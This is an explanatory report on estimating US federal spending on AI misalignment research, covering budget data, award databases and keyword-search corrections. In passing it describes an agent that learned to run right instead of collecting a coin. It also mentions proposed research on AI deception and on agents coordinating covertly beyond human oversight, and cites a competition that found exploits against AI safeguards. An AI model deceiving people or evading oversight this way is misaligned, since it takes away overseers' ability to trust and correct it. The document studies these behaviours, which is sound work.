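# Estimating US federal spending on misalignment-focused AI research

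## What counts as misalignment research, and how federal money reaches it

The United States government spends billions of dollars a year on artificial intelligence research. Part of that money supports work on misalignment, which occurs when AI systems pursue goals or behave in ways that their developers or users did not intend. No agency publishes a figure for that part, so anyone estimating it has to work from budget tables, award databases and programme announcements. Defensible estimates range from about one million dollars a year to several hundred million, largely because people differ on which research counts as misalignment research. The way agencies distribute the money also matters, since some of it never appears in an award database.

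### One agent, three failures

A small game-playing program makes the boundaries of misalignment research easier to see. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes and leaves it to work out the actions. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

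This agent could fail for lack of skill if it met a kind of obstacle that its training levels never contained, and died or got stuck. It could also fail because of an attack, if someone who knew how the network processes the screen altered a few pixels so that the agent mistook a pit for solid ground. Langosco and colleagues produced a different failure by moving the coin to random places. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had worked as well as going for the coin throughout training.

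Only the agent that runs past the coin is misaligned in the sense used here, which excludes failures caused by lack of skill or by an attacker. Research is misalignment-focused if its stated aim is to prevent, detect or correct misalignment.

Langosco and colleagues formalise the difference between a clumsy system and a competent one with the wrong goal. They compare two probabilities for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent met and did. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of that record if it came from something maximising some reward, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability if it came from a mechanism with no objective. They call a failure "goal misgeneralization" when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and yet, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They computed both quantities in a simple grid world.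 For CoinRun they ran further experiments, which favoured the explanation that the agent's goal was to "move right" over the rival explanation that it was heading for the wall. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the system be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise the failure counts as one of capability.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw the line somewhat differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They sort risks partly by who or what has bad intent. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know what its outputs will lead to. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does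 not know the line needs maintenance. "Knowingly" makes this definition of misalignment sound much narrower than the one above, although Shah and colleagues stretch the word to cover a bias that a model has merely learned as a kind of instinct. They sort risks this way because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes but to do much less against a system that pursues the wrong goal.

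### Which research answers which failure

Robustness research aims to keep systems working on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an image with doctored pixels. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines robustness in much the same way and treats it as often necessary for safety but never sufficient. Work on hostile inputs is called adversarial robustness and overlaps with computer security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Alignment research tries to make systems whose behaviour, goals and values are the intended ones, so it covers failures such as an agent running past the coin it was meant to collect.

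Robustness research and misalignment research overlap. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Varying the training data is a standard way to improve robustness, so a robustness grant can help with misalignment even if its title doesn't mention it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason for keeping them apart. An agent might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the results. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring is systematically off, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. The usual fix for poor performance in new settings may therefore do nothing or cause harm. The researchers who made the CoinRun repair already knew which false cue to break, and a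 developer who does not know what goal a system has learned cannot use the same method. It therefore seems fair to count some robustness projects as misalignment research, but plainly wrong to count all of them.

Interpretability, research into how a model arrives at its outputs, is harder still to place because it can serve all three purposes. Someone who could read the coin agent's internals might find that nothing in the network responds to the new obstacle, that a handful of pixels sets off its signal for solid ground, or that its choices depend on which direction is rightward and hardly at all on the coin. AI safety motivates many studies of networks' inner workings, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The survey also describes a long line of work with other aims, such as finding out whether a layer of a language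 model encodes sentence length or syntactic categories.

Even where safety is the motive, the link to misalignment can be indirect. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as a way to strengthen other defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some leading developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, but describes its distinctive practical value as still unclear.

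### Narrow, middle and broad counts

An estimate therefore needs a rule for how much research outside core misalignment work to include. Three rules recur below. The broadest is based on "trustworthy AI", the government's umbrella term for safety, robustness, interpretability, privacy and fairness.

| Count | What it includes | A project that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only misalignment-focused research | A test of whether an agent has learned the intended goal |
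| Middle | The narrow count, plus all interpretability and AI safety work | A method for finding which features of a résumé raise its score in an automated ranking |
| Broad | All trustworthy AI work | An algorithm that lets a model learn without private data |

The middle count includes work like the résumé project, which is useful interpretability research but is probably meant to detect unfair treatment of job applicants rather than misalignment.

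The résumé and privacy examples come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of grants from the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The study had no category for misalignment. Its analysts judged that roughly 10–15% of AI grant money went mainly to trustworthy AI. About 6% went to "robustness/safety" and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness, while privacy's share rose from under 1% to over 6%.

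A broad count based on those figures includes $10 to $15 of every $100. A middle count could include $2 to $8, depending on how much of the merged category is safety work, and a narrow count can't be calculated from them. One of the analysts' examples of robustness research is a project on training data that leads an image-recognition model to useful patterns instead of spurious ones. This approach is very similar to the fix that worked on the coin agent.

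### From the President's request to a payment

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 began on October 1, 2025. According to NSF's *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, the White House Office of Management and Budget sends agencies guidance in July of the previous calendar year (July 2024 for fiscal year 2026), the agencies draft proposals, and the Office makes the final decisions. The President then sends a request to Congress around the first Monday in February. The President sent the 2026 request late, on May 2, 2025.

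Congress, not the budget request, provides money through appropriations, which are laws that let agencies commit funds. Research money comes through 9 of the 12 regular appropriations bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). If Congress has not enacted these bills by October 1, it needs a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded. Agencies operated under continuing resolutions for all of fiscal year 2025.

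Congress also passes authorisations, which set up programmes and may name a spending level but provide no money. The request, the authorisation and the appropriation can differ widely. For fiscal year 2026, Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for NSF, $13.9 billion more than the President requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. That puts the request at about $3.9 billion. Congress then largely preserved core research funding across the science agencies when it finished its work at the end of January 2026, as ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports. Both the authorisation and the request were therefore poor estimates of actual spending.

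*Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), defines two steps that follow an agency's appropriation. The first is an obligation, a binding commitment to pay, which the agency records when it makes or increases an award. The second is an outlay, the payment itself. If an agency awards a university $600,000 in August 2025 for three years' work and commits the whole sum at once, it records a $600,000 obligation in fiscal year 2025, while the outlays continue until 2028 as the university spends the money. NCSES also points out that the federal budget has no separate account for research and development, and that most research money is part of general programme funding. An appropriations law therefore probably won't have a line for a project on misaligned agents.

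Agencies award the money in several legal forms. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency signs a contract when it mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's own use. It makes a grant when it mainly wants to support an activity that serves the public, such as a professor's research. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which agency staff take a substantial part in the work.

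Agencies also employ their own scientists and pay them directly from their appropriations. This in-house work involves no award, so it doesn't appear in award databases. Spending through contracts is hard to count for a different reason, because a single contract may cover running an entire national laboratory with hundreds of unrelated projects.

### The main funding agencies

The table gives estimated AI research funding for fiscal year 2025 at the six agencies that matter most here. The figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress. They include AI research of every kind, but only what each agency lists under the heading of artificial intelligence.

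| Agency | AI research, fiscal 2025 estimate | Usual route for the money |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $549 million | Grants to universities |
| Department of Energy | $401 million, plus $80 million at its nuclear security agency | National laboratories, which contractors mostly run; grants to universities |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | $324 million | Contracts and similar agreements with companies and universities, in programmes of a few years |
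| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $289 million | Grants to universities and hospitals; in-house laboratories |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $47 million | Largely in-house work |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | No separate figure | Contracts, on behalf of the intelligence agencies |

An agency's AI budget is a weak indicator of its relevance to misalignment research. NIH funds AI research mainly for medicine, while NIST, whose AI budget is less than a tenth of NSF's, houses the federal office that tests the most advanced commercial models. IARPA takes part in the programme behind the report but has no row in the report's budget tables, so estimates based on those tables omit its spending.

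### The change of vocabulary in 2025

That testing office has changed its name, and official language around it has changed too, so labels are a poor guide to content. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on June 3, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The trade publication MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety", though Lutnick indicated that concern for safety would stay. Some of the substance also changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his statement on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are mostly dangers of misuse. Other work continued under the new name. CAISI remained part of NIST, and the institute's taskforce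 on national-security testing had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. People who wanted research on misalignment also adopted the new terms. A week after the announcement, Kraprayoon's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025) proposed federal research on deception by AI models and on agents that coordinate covertly beyond human oversight, under the heading of "assurance and security". The National Science and Technology Council now lists research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" under security and resilience, in the same sentence as defences against cyber threats and data exposure.

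## Official totals for federal AI research

One way to estimate federal spending on misalignment research is to start with the government's published total for all AI research and work out what share of it focuses on misalignment. The National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement gives totals of about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2024 and $4.2 billion for 2025. The supplement's previous edition gave a 2024 figure almost $1 billion lower.

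### How agencies report AI research

Agencies report their computing research spending to the White House under twelve subject headings called Program Component Areas, which include artificial intelligence, robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data. They report all the money for a piece of work under the heading for its main subject. NITRD, the interagency computing research programme that collects the figures, calls the money under the AI heading "Core AI". If work under another heading also supports AI, the agency separately reports how much of that money does so, and NITRD calls this amount "AI Crosscut".

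Suppose an agency spends $10 million on a rescue robot, including $3 million on software that learns to plan the robot's route. The agency reports $10 million under robotics, nothing under AI, and $3 million in the crosscut. The official AI total is the amount reported under AI (the core amount) plus the crosscut, so it includes $3 million from this project.

| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total | Status |
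|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,237.0m | $1,674.3m | $3,911.3m | Actual (final budget authority) |
| 2025 | $2,357.4m | $1,833.9m | $4,191.3m | Estimated from enacted appropriations |
| 2026 | $1,834.0m | $988.8m | $2,822.8m | Proposed in the President's request |

Budget authority is legal permission to make obligations, so even the "actual" column is not a sum of awards or payments, and it won't match a total built from an award database.

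The crosscut is also less precise than its decimal places suggest. NIH accounts for more than half of it. NIH classed 40.3% of its large-scale data research as AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request, even though the request cut the underlying budget by about two-fifths. Its shares under most other headings also barely change. NIH seems to apply a fixed percentage to each heading rather than add up projects.

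### What Congress enacted for 2026, and the request for 2027

The $2.8 billion for 2026 is a request, and Congress gave all five of the main research agencies more than the President had proposed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. There is no enacted total for AI, because appropriations laws generally set amounts for broad accounts. The Senate Appropriations Committee, for example, names AI as one use of NSF's $7.18 billion research account but gives no amount for it. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), published in April, lists the agency's AI spending for 2026 as "TBD".

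A rough lower estimate for total federal AI research spending in 2026 is $3.2 billion. This assumes that NSF kept its AI spending at the 2025 level and that every other agency received only what the President proposed. NSF's part of the AI total was $890.1 million in 2025 and $516.7 million in the 2026 request, but Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion overall, more than twice what the President had requested. The true total is probably higher, because Congress also gave other agencies more than he requested.

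Congress was more specific about NIST. The statement that accompanied the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work. Up to $10 million of that is for expanding the work through CAISI, NIST's AI testing office.

The President's 2027 budget request includes $655.2 million for AI at NSF, 32% below NSF's own figure for 2025. NIST would receive $73 million for AI, up from the $56 million enacted for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. Almost all of the increase would go to CAISI, bringing its budget to $27 million.

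### Why the 2024 total rose by $0.9 billion

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) gave the AI total for 2024 as $2,977.5 million. The figure in the 2026 edition is $933.8 million higher. The Council doesn't explain the difference, but comparing the two editions agency by agency shows where it arose.

| Agency | 2024 total, older edition | 2024 total, newer edition | Change |
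|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear security agency | $183.3m | $407.5m | +$224.2m |
| NSF | $602.6m | $824.9m | +$222.3m |
| NIH | $1,060.2m | $1,270.1m | +$209.9m |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | $714.5m | $805.6m | +$91.1m |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | $50.6m | $135.6m | +$85.0m |
| All others | $366.3m | $467.6m | +$101.3m |

Both editions include the Defense Department and DARPA, so defence coverage does not explain the increase. The two agencies together account for about a tenth of it.

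Supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular appropriations, explain a similar amount of the rise, at least $78.3 million ($47.5 million at the Food and Drug Administration and $30.8 million at NSF). The newer edition includes these funds in the main total, but the older one did not. The older edition also lists exactly $47.5 million in supplemental funds for the Food and Drug Administration, but dates it to 2023, so this is probably the same money assigned to a different year.

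The remaining gap of roughly $760 million, four-fifths of the total, must come from civilian agencies revising what they reported. Some of this may reflect real spending. The older figures were based on appropriations Congress had just enacted, while the newer ones record final budget authority. An agency such as NSF, which chooses among researchers' proposals, can't know in advance exactly how much of its money will go to AI. NSF's reported total for all computing research also rose between the editions, from $1,766.0 million to $2,014.7 million, so its higher AI figure is at least part of a wider increase.

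At NIH the change looks much more like relabelling. Its reported computing research rose by only 3% between the editions, while the AI part rose by 20%. In the older edition, NIH counted 30.5% of its large-scale data research as AI in every year shown, compared with 40.3% in the newer edition. The higher percentage alone adds about $130 million to the 2024 total without any new projects.

The Department of Energy also widened its count. It had reported no AI in its cybersecurity research or its supercomputing facilities for 2024, but the newer edition lists $38.1 million and $51.2 million, respectively. The figures don't show whether the department found AI work it had overlooked or loosened its definition of AI work.

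The revision changes any estimate made by multiplying the total by an assumed share. If 1% of federal AI research spending went to misalignment, the amount for 2024 would be $30 million using the older total and $39 million using the newer one. Using only the newer edition's figure for core AI, it would be $22 million.

### Is the $3.3 billion figure "non-defense"?

The most familiar official figure is $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025. As first published by the National Science and Technology Council, it was the President's request of $3,316.1 million, about a fifth of which ($676.1 million) was for the Defense Department and DARPA. Without them, the request was $2,640.0 million. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the $3.3 billion as the amount the government "invested" that year in "non-defense" AI research,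 which is wrong on both counts for the figure as first published.

The mistake is easy to make because NITRD calls the series "nondefense" on the web page that presents it, even though the agencies listed there include the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force.

By coincidence, the description now fits fairly well. The newer estimate for 2025 is $3,336.8 million without the Defense Department and DARPA. That still includes $85.5 million from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

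### Several totals for one agency

NSF's grants matter more than any other agency's for estimates based on award databases, but its AI spending has no settled figure either. The numbers in the supplements differ from those in NSF's own budget requests.

| NSF spending on AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older supplement (November 2024) | $602.6m | $690.5m (request) | – |
| Newer supplement (May 2026) | $824.9m | $890.1m | $516.7m |
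| NSF's own budget requests | $635.7m | $965.2m | $655.2m |

NSF's own count is $189 million below the newer supplement for 2024 and $75 million above it for 2025, so no simple correction converts one into the other. The agency's web page, *Super Intelligence*, gives a figure of "over $700 million each year". The page's title follows a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to use that term. The figure fits the newer supplement's totals for 2024 and 2025 but is too high for NSF's own 2024 count.

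NSF's AI total rose 52% from 2024 to 2025 while the agency's main research account stayed at $7,176.5 million, so the increase is hard to take at face value. NSF may have moved about $330 million into AI from other fields, or it may have begun to count more of its existing research as AI. According to a note in NSF's 2026 budget request, the AI amounts may overlap with those for other topics, so a biology project that uses machine learning could count towards both AI and biotechnology.

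The same request breaks down the 2024 figure by NSF's directorates, the large divisions that make its grants. The computing directorate supplied $342.2 million of the $635.7 million. Most of the rest came from engineering, from mathematics and physical sciences, and from the directorate that turns research into products. The Federation of American Scientists found that 10–15% of AI grant money went to trustworthy AI, but that finding covers only the computing directorate, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share in a programme that uses AI to study materials.

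### Where misalignment would sit

The National Science and Technology Council describes six focus areas under the AI heading. Research on misalignment fits most naturally under security and resilience, the area that includes interpretability, controllability and steerability. The Council gives no dollar amount for any of the six areas. Its tables divide the money only by agency and by Program Component Area.

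Even a figure for security and resilience would not show how much was spent on misalignment research, because the area also covers defence against attackers and some misalignment research would belong elsewhere. A benchmark that tests whether an agent has learned the intended goal could go under standards and evaluation, and a new training method under next-generation AI research. If the agent were a robot, the whole project might be reported under robotics and count toward the AI total only through the crosscut.

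One phrase in the reporting notes comes close to naming misalignment. NITRD gives cybersecurity challenges unique to AI, such as the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals", as an example of core AI research. A system with flawed goals is misaligned, but NITRD is concerned with attackers who exploit the flaw.

Agencies sometimes explain changes in their budgets, but they tend to combine several purposes in one sum. In the older supplement, the Department of Energy attributes a $28.8 million increase in AI research to trustworthy AI, privacy technologies, AI for computational science and a graduate fellowship. It does not divide the amount among them, so using the figure even in a broad count would require guessing.

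CAISI's budget is the closest thing to a separate line for alignment research, but it also covers other work. The House Science Committee reports that $11 million of the increase planned for 2027 would expand the testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research on evaluating the most advanced models and for publishing the results. Some of those evaluations might test for misaligned behaviour, and others will concern hacking or how Chinese models compare with American ones. Counting the whole $27 million as misalignment research would overstate CAISI's contribution, perhaps by a lot, but leaving it out would miss any tests for misalignment that CAISI runs.

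### What the totals leave out

The National Science and Technology Council does not mention classified research, so readers can't tell whether its defence figures include any. Two intelligence agencies, IARPA and the National Security Agency, take part in the reporting programme but have no rows in the budget tables. The Council also doesn't name the National Security Agency among the offices whose spending makes up the Defense Department's total. If either agency pays for research on misaligned systems, the official total probably omits it.

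Some openly announced money may be missing too. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for use by AI systems and the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million to speed up its work with AI. Neither sum is among the supplemental funds that the Council's notes list as included in the 2025 figures. Including them would add $265 million to the total for AI but probably nothing to a narrow count, because both are for using AI rather than making it safer.

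## Finding relevant awards by keyword search

The official totals do not separate out misalignment research, but an estimator can also work from individual awards. Public databases list each award with its amount and some description of the work. The usual method is to search the descriptions for terms such as "AI alignment" and add up the amounts of the matching awards. That sum will almost certainly be wrong, because any list of terms picks up unrelated awards and misses relevant ones, but the estimator can measure both errors and correct for them.

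### What the award databases hold

| Database | Awards it holds | Text that a keyword search covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Award Search | NSF awards, complete for those made after 1976 | Title, abstract and some other fields | Every other agency |
| NIH RePORTER | Awards from NIH, several other health agencies and the Department of Veterans Affairs | Title, abstract and a list of scientific terms | Most AI research outside medicine |
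| USAspending | Grants, contracts, loans and other assistance from across the government | Mainly a short description of each transaction | Abstracts |

NSF Award Search is the best of the three tools for university research on misalignment, but guides to it differ on which fields a simple search covers. The University of North Carolina's guide, *NSF Award Search*, lists the title, abstract and award number. A General Services Administration guide adds names, institutions and programmes. If the second guide is right, a search for "safety" will match every award from a programme with that word in its name, even if the award's abstract has nothing to do with safety.

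RePORTER covers NIH and other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to UNC's *NIH RePORTER*. For projects funded since fiscal year 2008, software generates the scientific terms by extracting concepts from each project's title, abstract and specific aims, and from the researcher's statement of its relevance to public health, according to an archived NIH help page. A search can therefore match a project even if the search word is in neither its title nor its abstract.

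Only USAspending covers the Department of Energy and DARPA, and its award descriptions are poor. Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a 2019 workshop that USAspending data are often missing or mislabelled, and that transactions often contain little descriptive information (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020, *Measurement in AI Policy*).

*One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes how public housing officials used crime-prevention grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to buy security cameras, and how some then used facial recognition to track their tenants. Neither the cameras nor the facial recognition appears in the department's spending records. A DARPA contract to study agents that learn the wrong goal could be just as hard to recognise if its description is only "machine learning research".

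None of the three databases includes in-house research or classified awards, and no choice of search terms can make up for that.

### Running the search

An estimator looking for NSF and NIH awards on misalignment first has to choose search terms and know how each database combines them. NSF's search returns only awards that contain all the words entered, so typing "alignment interpretability oversight" finds very little. Searching for each term separately and merging the results finds more. NIH's RePORTER also requires every term by default, but it has an "Or" setting and accepts quotation marks around an exact phrase. *awardFindR grant search* describes a free program that runs one list of terms across NSF, NIH, USAspending and a dozen or so private foundations.

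The estimator next sets the dates and agencies. According to UVA Research Development, an office at the University of Virginia, RePORTER shows only active projects unless the user picks a fiscal year or "All FY". An estimator who overlooks this setting will miss most older awards and may conclude that funding has risen steeply. The awardFindR program starts at January 1, 2019 unless the user enters another date.

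NSF's website exports up to 3,000 search results at once, and its count of matches is accurate only up to that number, according to NSF's *Award Search Overview*. For a broad term such as "machine learning", the estimator may have to search year by year. Programmers can fetch the records directly, but NSF supplies at most 25 results per page, so 3,000 awards take 120 requests. An archived NSF help page also mentions files containing all the awards made in a calendar year. These files are useful later because they include the awards that did not match the search.

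One award may match several search terms, so merging the results creates duplicates. The estimator should remove repeated award numbers but keep awards that have the same abstract and different numbers. When several universities collaborate, NSF often gives each its own award, with the same abstract but separate money. NSF and NIH grants also appear in USAspending, so anyone who adds that database must count those grants only once. RePORTER creates a new record for each year a project is funded, and each record represents different money.

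Finally, someone has to read at least a sample of the abstracts. A few large awards often account for much of the money, so it makes sense to read all of those and a random sample of the rest.

### Precision, recall and the corrected total

Precision is the share of search results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant awards that the search finds. Both are usually percentages of awards, but an estimate of spending needs percentages of dollars. Let $F$ be the dollars in all the awards found, $R$ the dollars in the relevant ones among them, and $T$ the true total that the estimator wants to know. Then precision is $p = R/F$ and recall is $r = R/T$. Rearranging gives

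$$T = \frac{R}{r} = F \times \frac{p}{r}$$

In words, the true total equals the dollars found, times precision, divided by recall.

In an invented example, a search finds 50 awards worth $40 million. An analyst reads them all and judges that 20, worth $12 million, are about misalignment. Precision is 40% by number of awards but 30% by dollars, because the irrelevant awards are larger on average.

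Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of relevant awards. The analyst can collect some relevant awards without using the search, for instance from the funding acknowledgements in papers on misalignment or from researchers' websites, and check how many the search found. Suppose the analyst collects ten awards worth $10 million in total, and the search found all but two, worth $2.5 million each. Recall is then 80% by number and 50% by dollars. The corrected total is $40 million × 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or $24 million. Using the percentages by number would have given $20 million.

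Ecologists use the same reasoning to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about half of the fish in the lake. This works only if marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch the second time. The equivalent condition probably fails for awards, because an analyst who looks for papers on "AI alignment" will mostly collect awards that use the same vocabulary as the search. Recall will then seem higher than it is, and the corrected total will be too low.

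A short list also makes the estimate less reliable. If the search in the example had found one of the two large awards it missed, it would have found $14.5 million in relevant awards instead of $12 million, and recall would have been 75%. The corrected total would be $14.5 million ÷ 0.75, or about $19.3 million. One award on a list of ten changes the estimate by almost $5 million, so published estimates that use this method should include the length of the list.

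Reading a random sample of the awards that did not match works badly for a rare subject, although it avoids the bias towards familiar vocabulary. Suppose NSF made 10,000 AI awards over the period, and 20 relevant ones are among the 9,950 that did not match. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them about two times in three. In that case, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the search had missed nothing.

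### Ambiguous words and missing words

"Alignment" is the most obvious search term but one of the worst, because other fields use the word too. Biologists use it for lining up DNA or protein sequences to compare them, engineers for positioning lasers and lenses, and education researchers for matching lessons to official standards. Engineers also use "control" for keeping aircraft, motors and power grids stable, in a field much older than AI. "Safety" appears in research on roads, chemical plants and food.

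A search for one word can return awards on very different subjects. Documentation from rOpenSci, a group that publishes free research software, includes a search of NSF awards for the word "illicit". One resulting abstract begins with drug abuse, another with attacks on computer processors, and a third with people who live and work in marginalised urban areas.

Requiring a second word such as "AI" alongside "alignment" removes only some of the false matches, because biologists now use machine learning to align sequences too. Searching for the exact phrase "AI alignment" removes nearly all of the rest, but it also excludes any relevant project described in other words.

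There may be many of those. The experiment with the coin-collecting agent is a clear case of misalignment research, and yet its title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contains none of the words "alignment", "misalignment", "safety" and "control". Several other fields work on parts of the same problem under their own names:

- Verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system will always meet a stated requirement. A project might prove that a learned controller never pursues its target through a forbidden area.
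- Reward learning means working out what people want from their choices, demonstrations or corrections, instead of writing down a reward by hand. A better reward makes it less likely that the system will learn an unintended goal.
- Research on human-robot interaction includes robots that ask for help when they are unsure what a person wants. An abstract might present this as a way to make household robots more useful, with no mention of risk.

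Adding these terms raises recall but lowers precision, because most verification research is about ordinary software and most research on human-robot interaction has other aims. This is usually worthwhile, because a reader can discard irrelevant results but will never see the relevant awards that a narrower search misses. The main drawback of a broad list is the time it takes to read the results.

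Even after reading the award, two careful people may disagree about whether a reward-learning project aims to prevent misalignment or just to build a better robot. They would then calculate different precision for the same search, and no correction formula can remove that difference.

### Searches of notices, grants and contracts

Bateyko and Levy provide some of the few real figures for precision and recall in federal grant records, although they searched for AI in general. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity (documents inviting grant applications) from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the full text for 13 terms taken from White House guidance, including "machine learning", "reinforcement learning" and "foundation model".

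The search matched 633 notices, of which 407 were kept after being read, a precision of 64% by number of notices. Some of the discarded notices mentioned machine learning only in a standard appendix, and others referred to a third party's use of AI.

Precision is much lower if the goal is to find AI research. Of the 407 notices, 124 (20% of the original matches) offered money for AI as a research area. Another 60 sought an AI tool as a main result, which sometimes involved research. The remaining 223 supported training or business partnerships, or suggested AI as a way to do something else, such as identifying tenants at risk of eviction. Misalignment research is a much smaller target than any of these groups, so a search for it would be even less precise unless the terms were much more specific.

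Bateyko and Levy also searched the summaries of the 407 relevant notices for the same terms. Only 68 summaries (17%) contained any of them, so a search of summaries alone would have missed the other 339 notices. Even 17% probably overestimates recall, because the full-text search will have missed notices that described AI in other ways. Bateyko and Levy mention "big data" as an older phrase that was not on their list.

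Keyword search worked somewhat better on spending records. Bateyko and Levy checked 31,508 USAspending transactions from fiscal year 2024, covering 55 grant programmes whose notices mentioned AI. The records of 19 programmes contained no AI term. Bateyko and Levy point out that some of these records may be accurate, since a recipient may not have used AI even if the agency encouraged it.

These figures show how much the length of a description matters, but an estimator should not put 17% into the formula for an NSF search. Bateyko and Levy counted notices rather than dollars, and their collection contains nothing from NSF or NIH, which post funding notices on their own websites. NSF abstracts are also probably more informative than many of the summaries Bateyko and Levy searched.

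Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) found in *Spurring Science*, a CSET study, that the two missing agencies made about two-thirds of all federal grants between 2017 and May 2023. They identified AI grants using Dimensions, a commercial research database whose software assigns each grant to a field of research, rather than by keyword search. They counted the grants under "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", which gave 19,459 AI grants out of 235,692, or about 8%.

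Schoeberl and Dohmen also read the titles and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen grants and found that the software's labels were mostly right. But a random sample of 200 would contain only about 17 AI grants, too few to measure the AI label's precision closely. The label is broad enough to include image processing, and it has no subdivision for misalignment. Schoeberl and Dohmen call for research on which topics within AI the agencies fund.

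In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted every new federal contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. They found 1,743 such contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and might eventually pay up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the $91.8 billion.

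This rule counts purchases of AI as well as research on it, and it counts the full value of a large computing contract that lists AI among other services. It also misses contracts whose descriptions mention only "machine learning" or "autonomous systems". False matches are the bigger problem for an estimate of misalignment research. Wrongly classing 0.1% of the $7.2 billion as misalignment research would add about $3 million a year, several times the lowest estimates of total federal spending on it.

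Denford and colleagues don't describe checking their matches by hand, so their study gives no precision estimate to use as a correction. According to a CSET summary of a July 2023 report on scientific papers, CSET researchers found that the method used to identify AI research changes the findings. The choice of method surely affects findings about awards too.

### When the vocabulary changes

Even a search with known errors can misstate growth if the errors change over time. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the government spends $20 million on misalignment research every year. In the first year, a quarter of that money goes to projects whose abstracts use the estimator's terms. Five years later, the terms are fashionable and the share is three-quarters. The search finds $5 million in the first year and $15 million in the last, so spending seems to have tripled although it has not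 changed.

At the 2019 workshop, Page gave a similar warning about AI as a whole, saying that agencies might relabel existing programmes with AI keywords and so inflate estimates of growth. Relabelling could account for some of the increase in the contract study, which found more than ten times the $675 million committed in the previous period. Much of that increase is probably real, given how quickly the government has taken up AI, but a search for two terms cannot separate new AI contracts from contracts that officials would once have described as data analysis.

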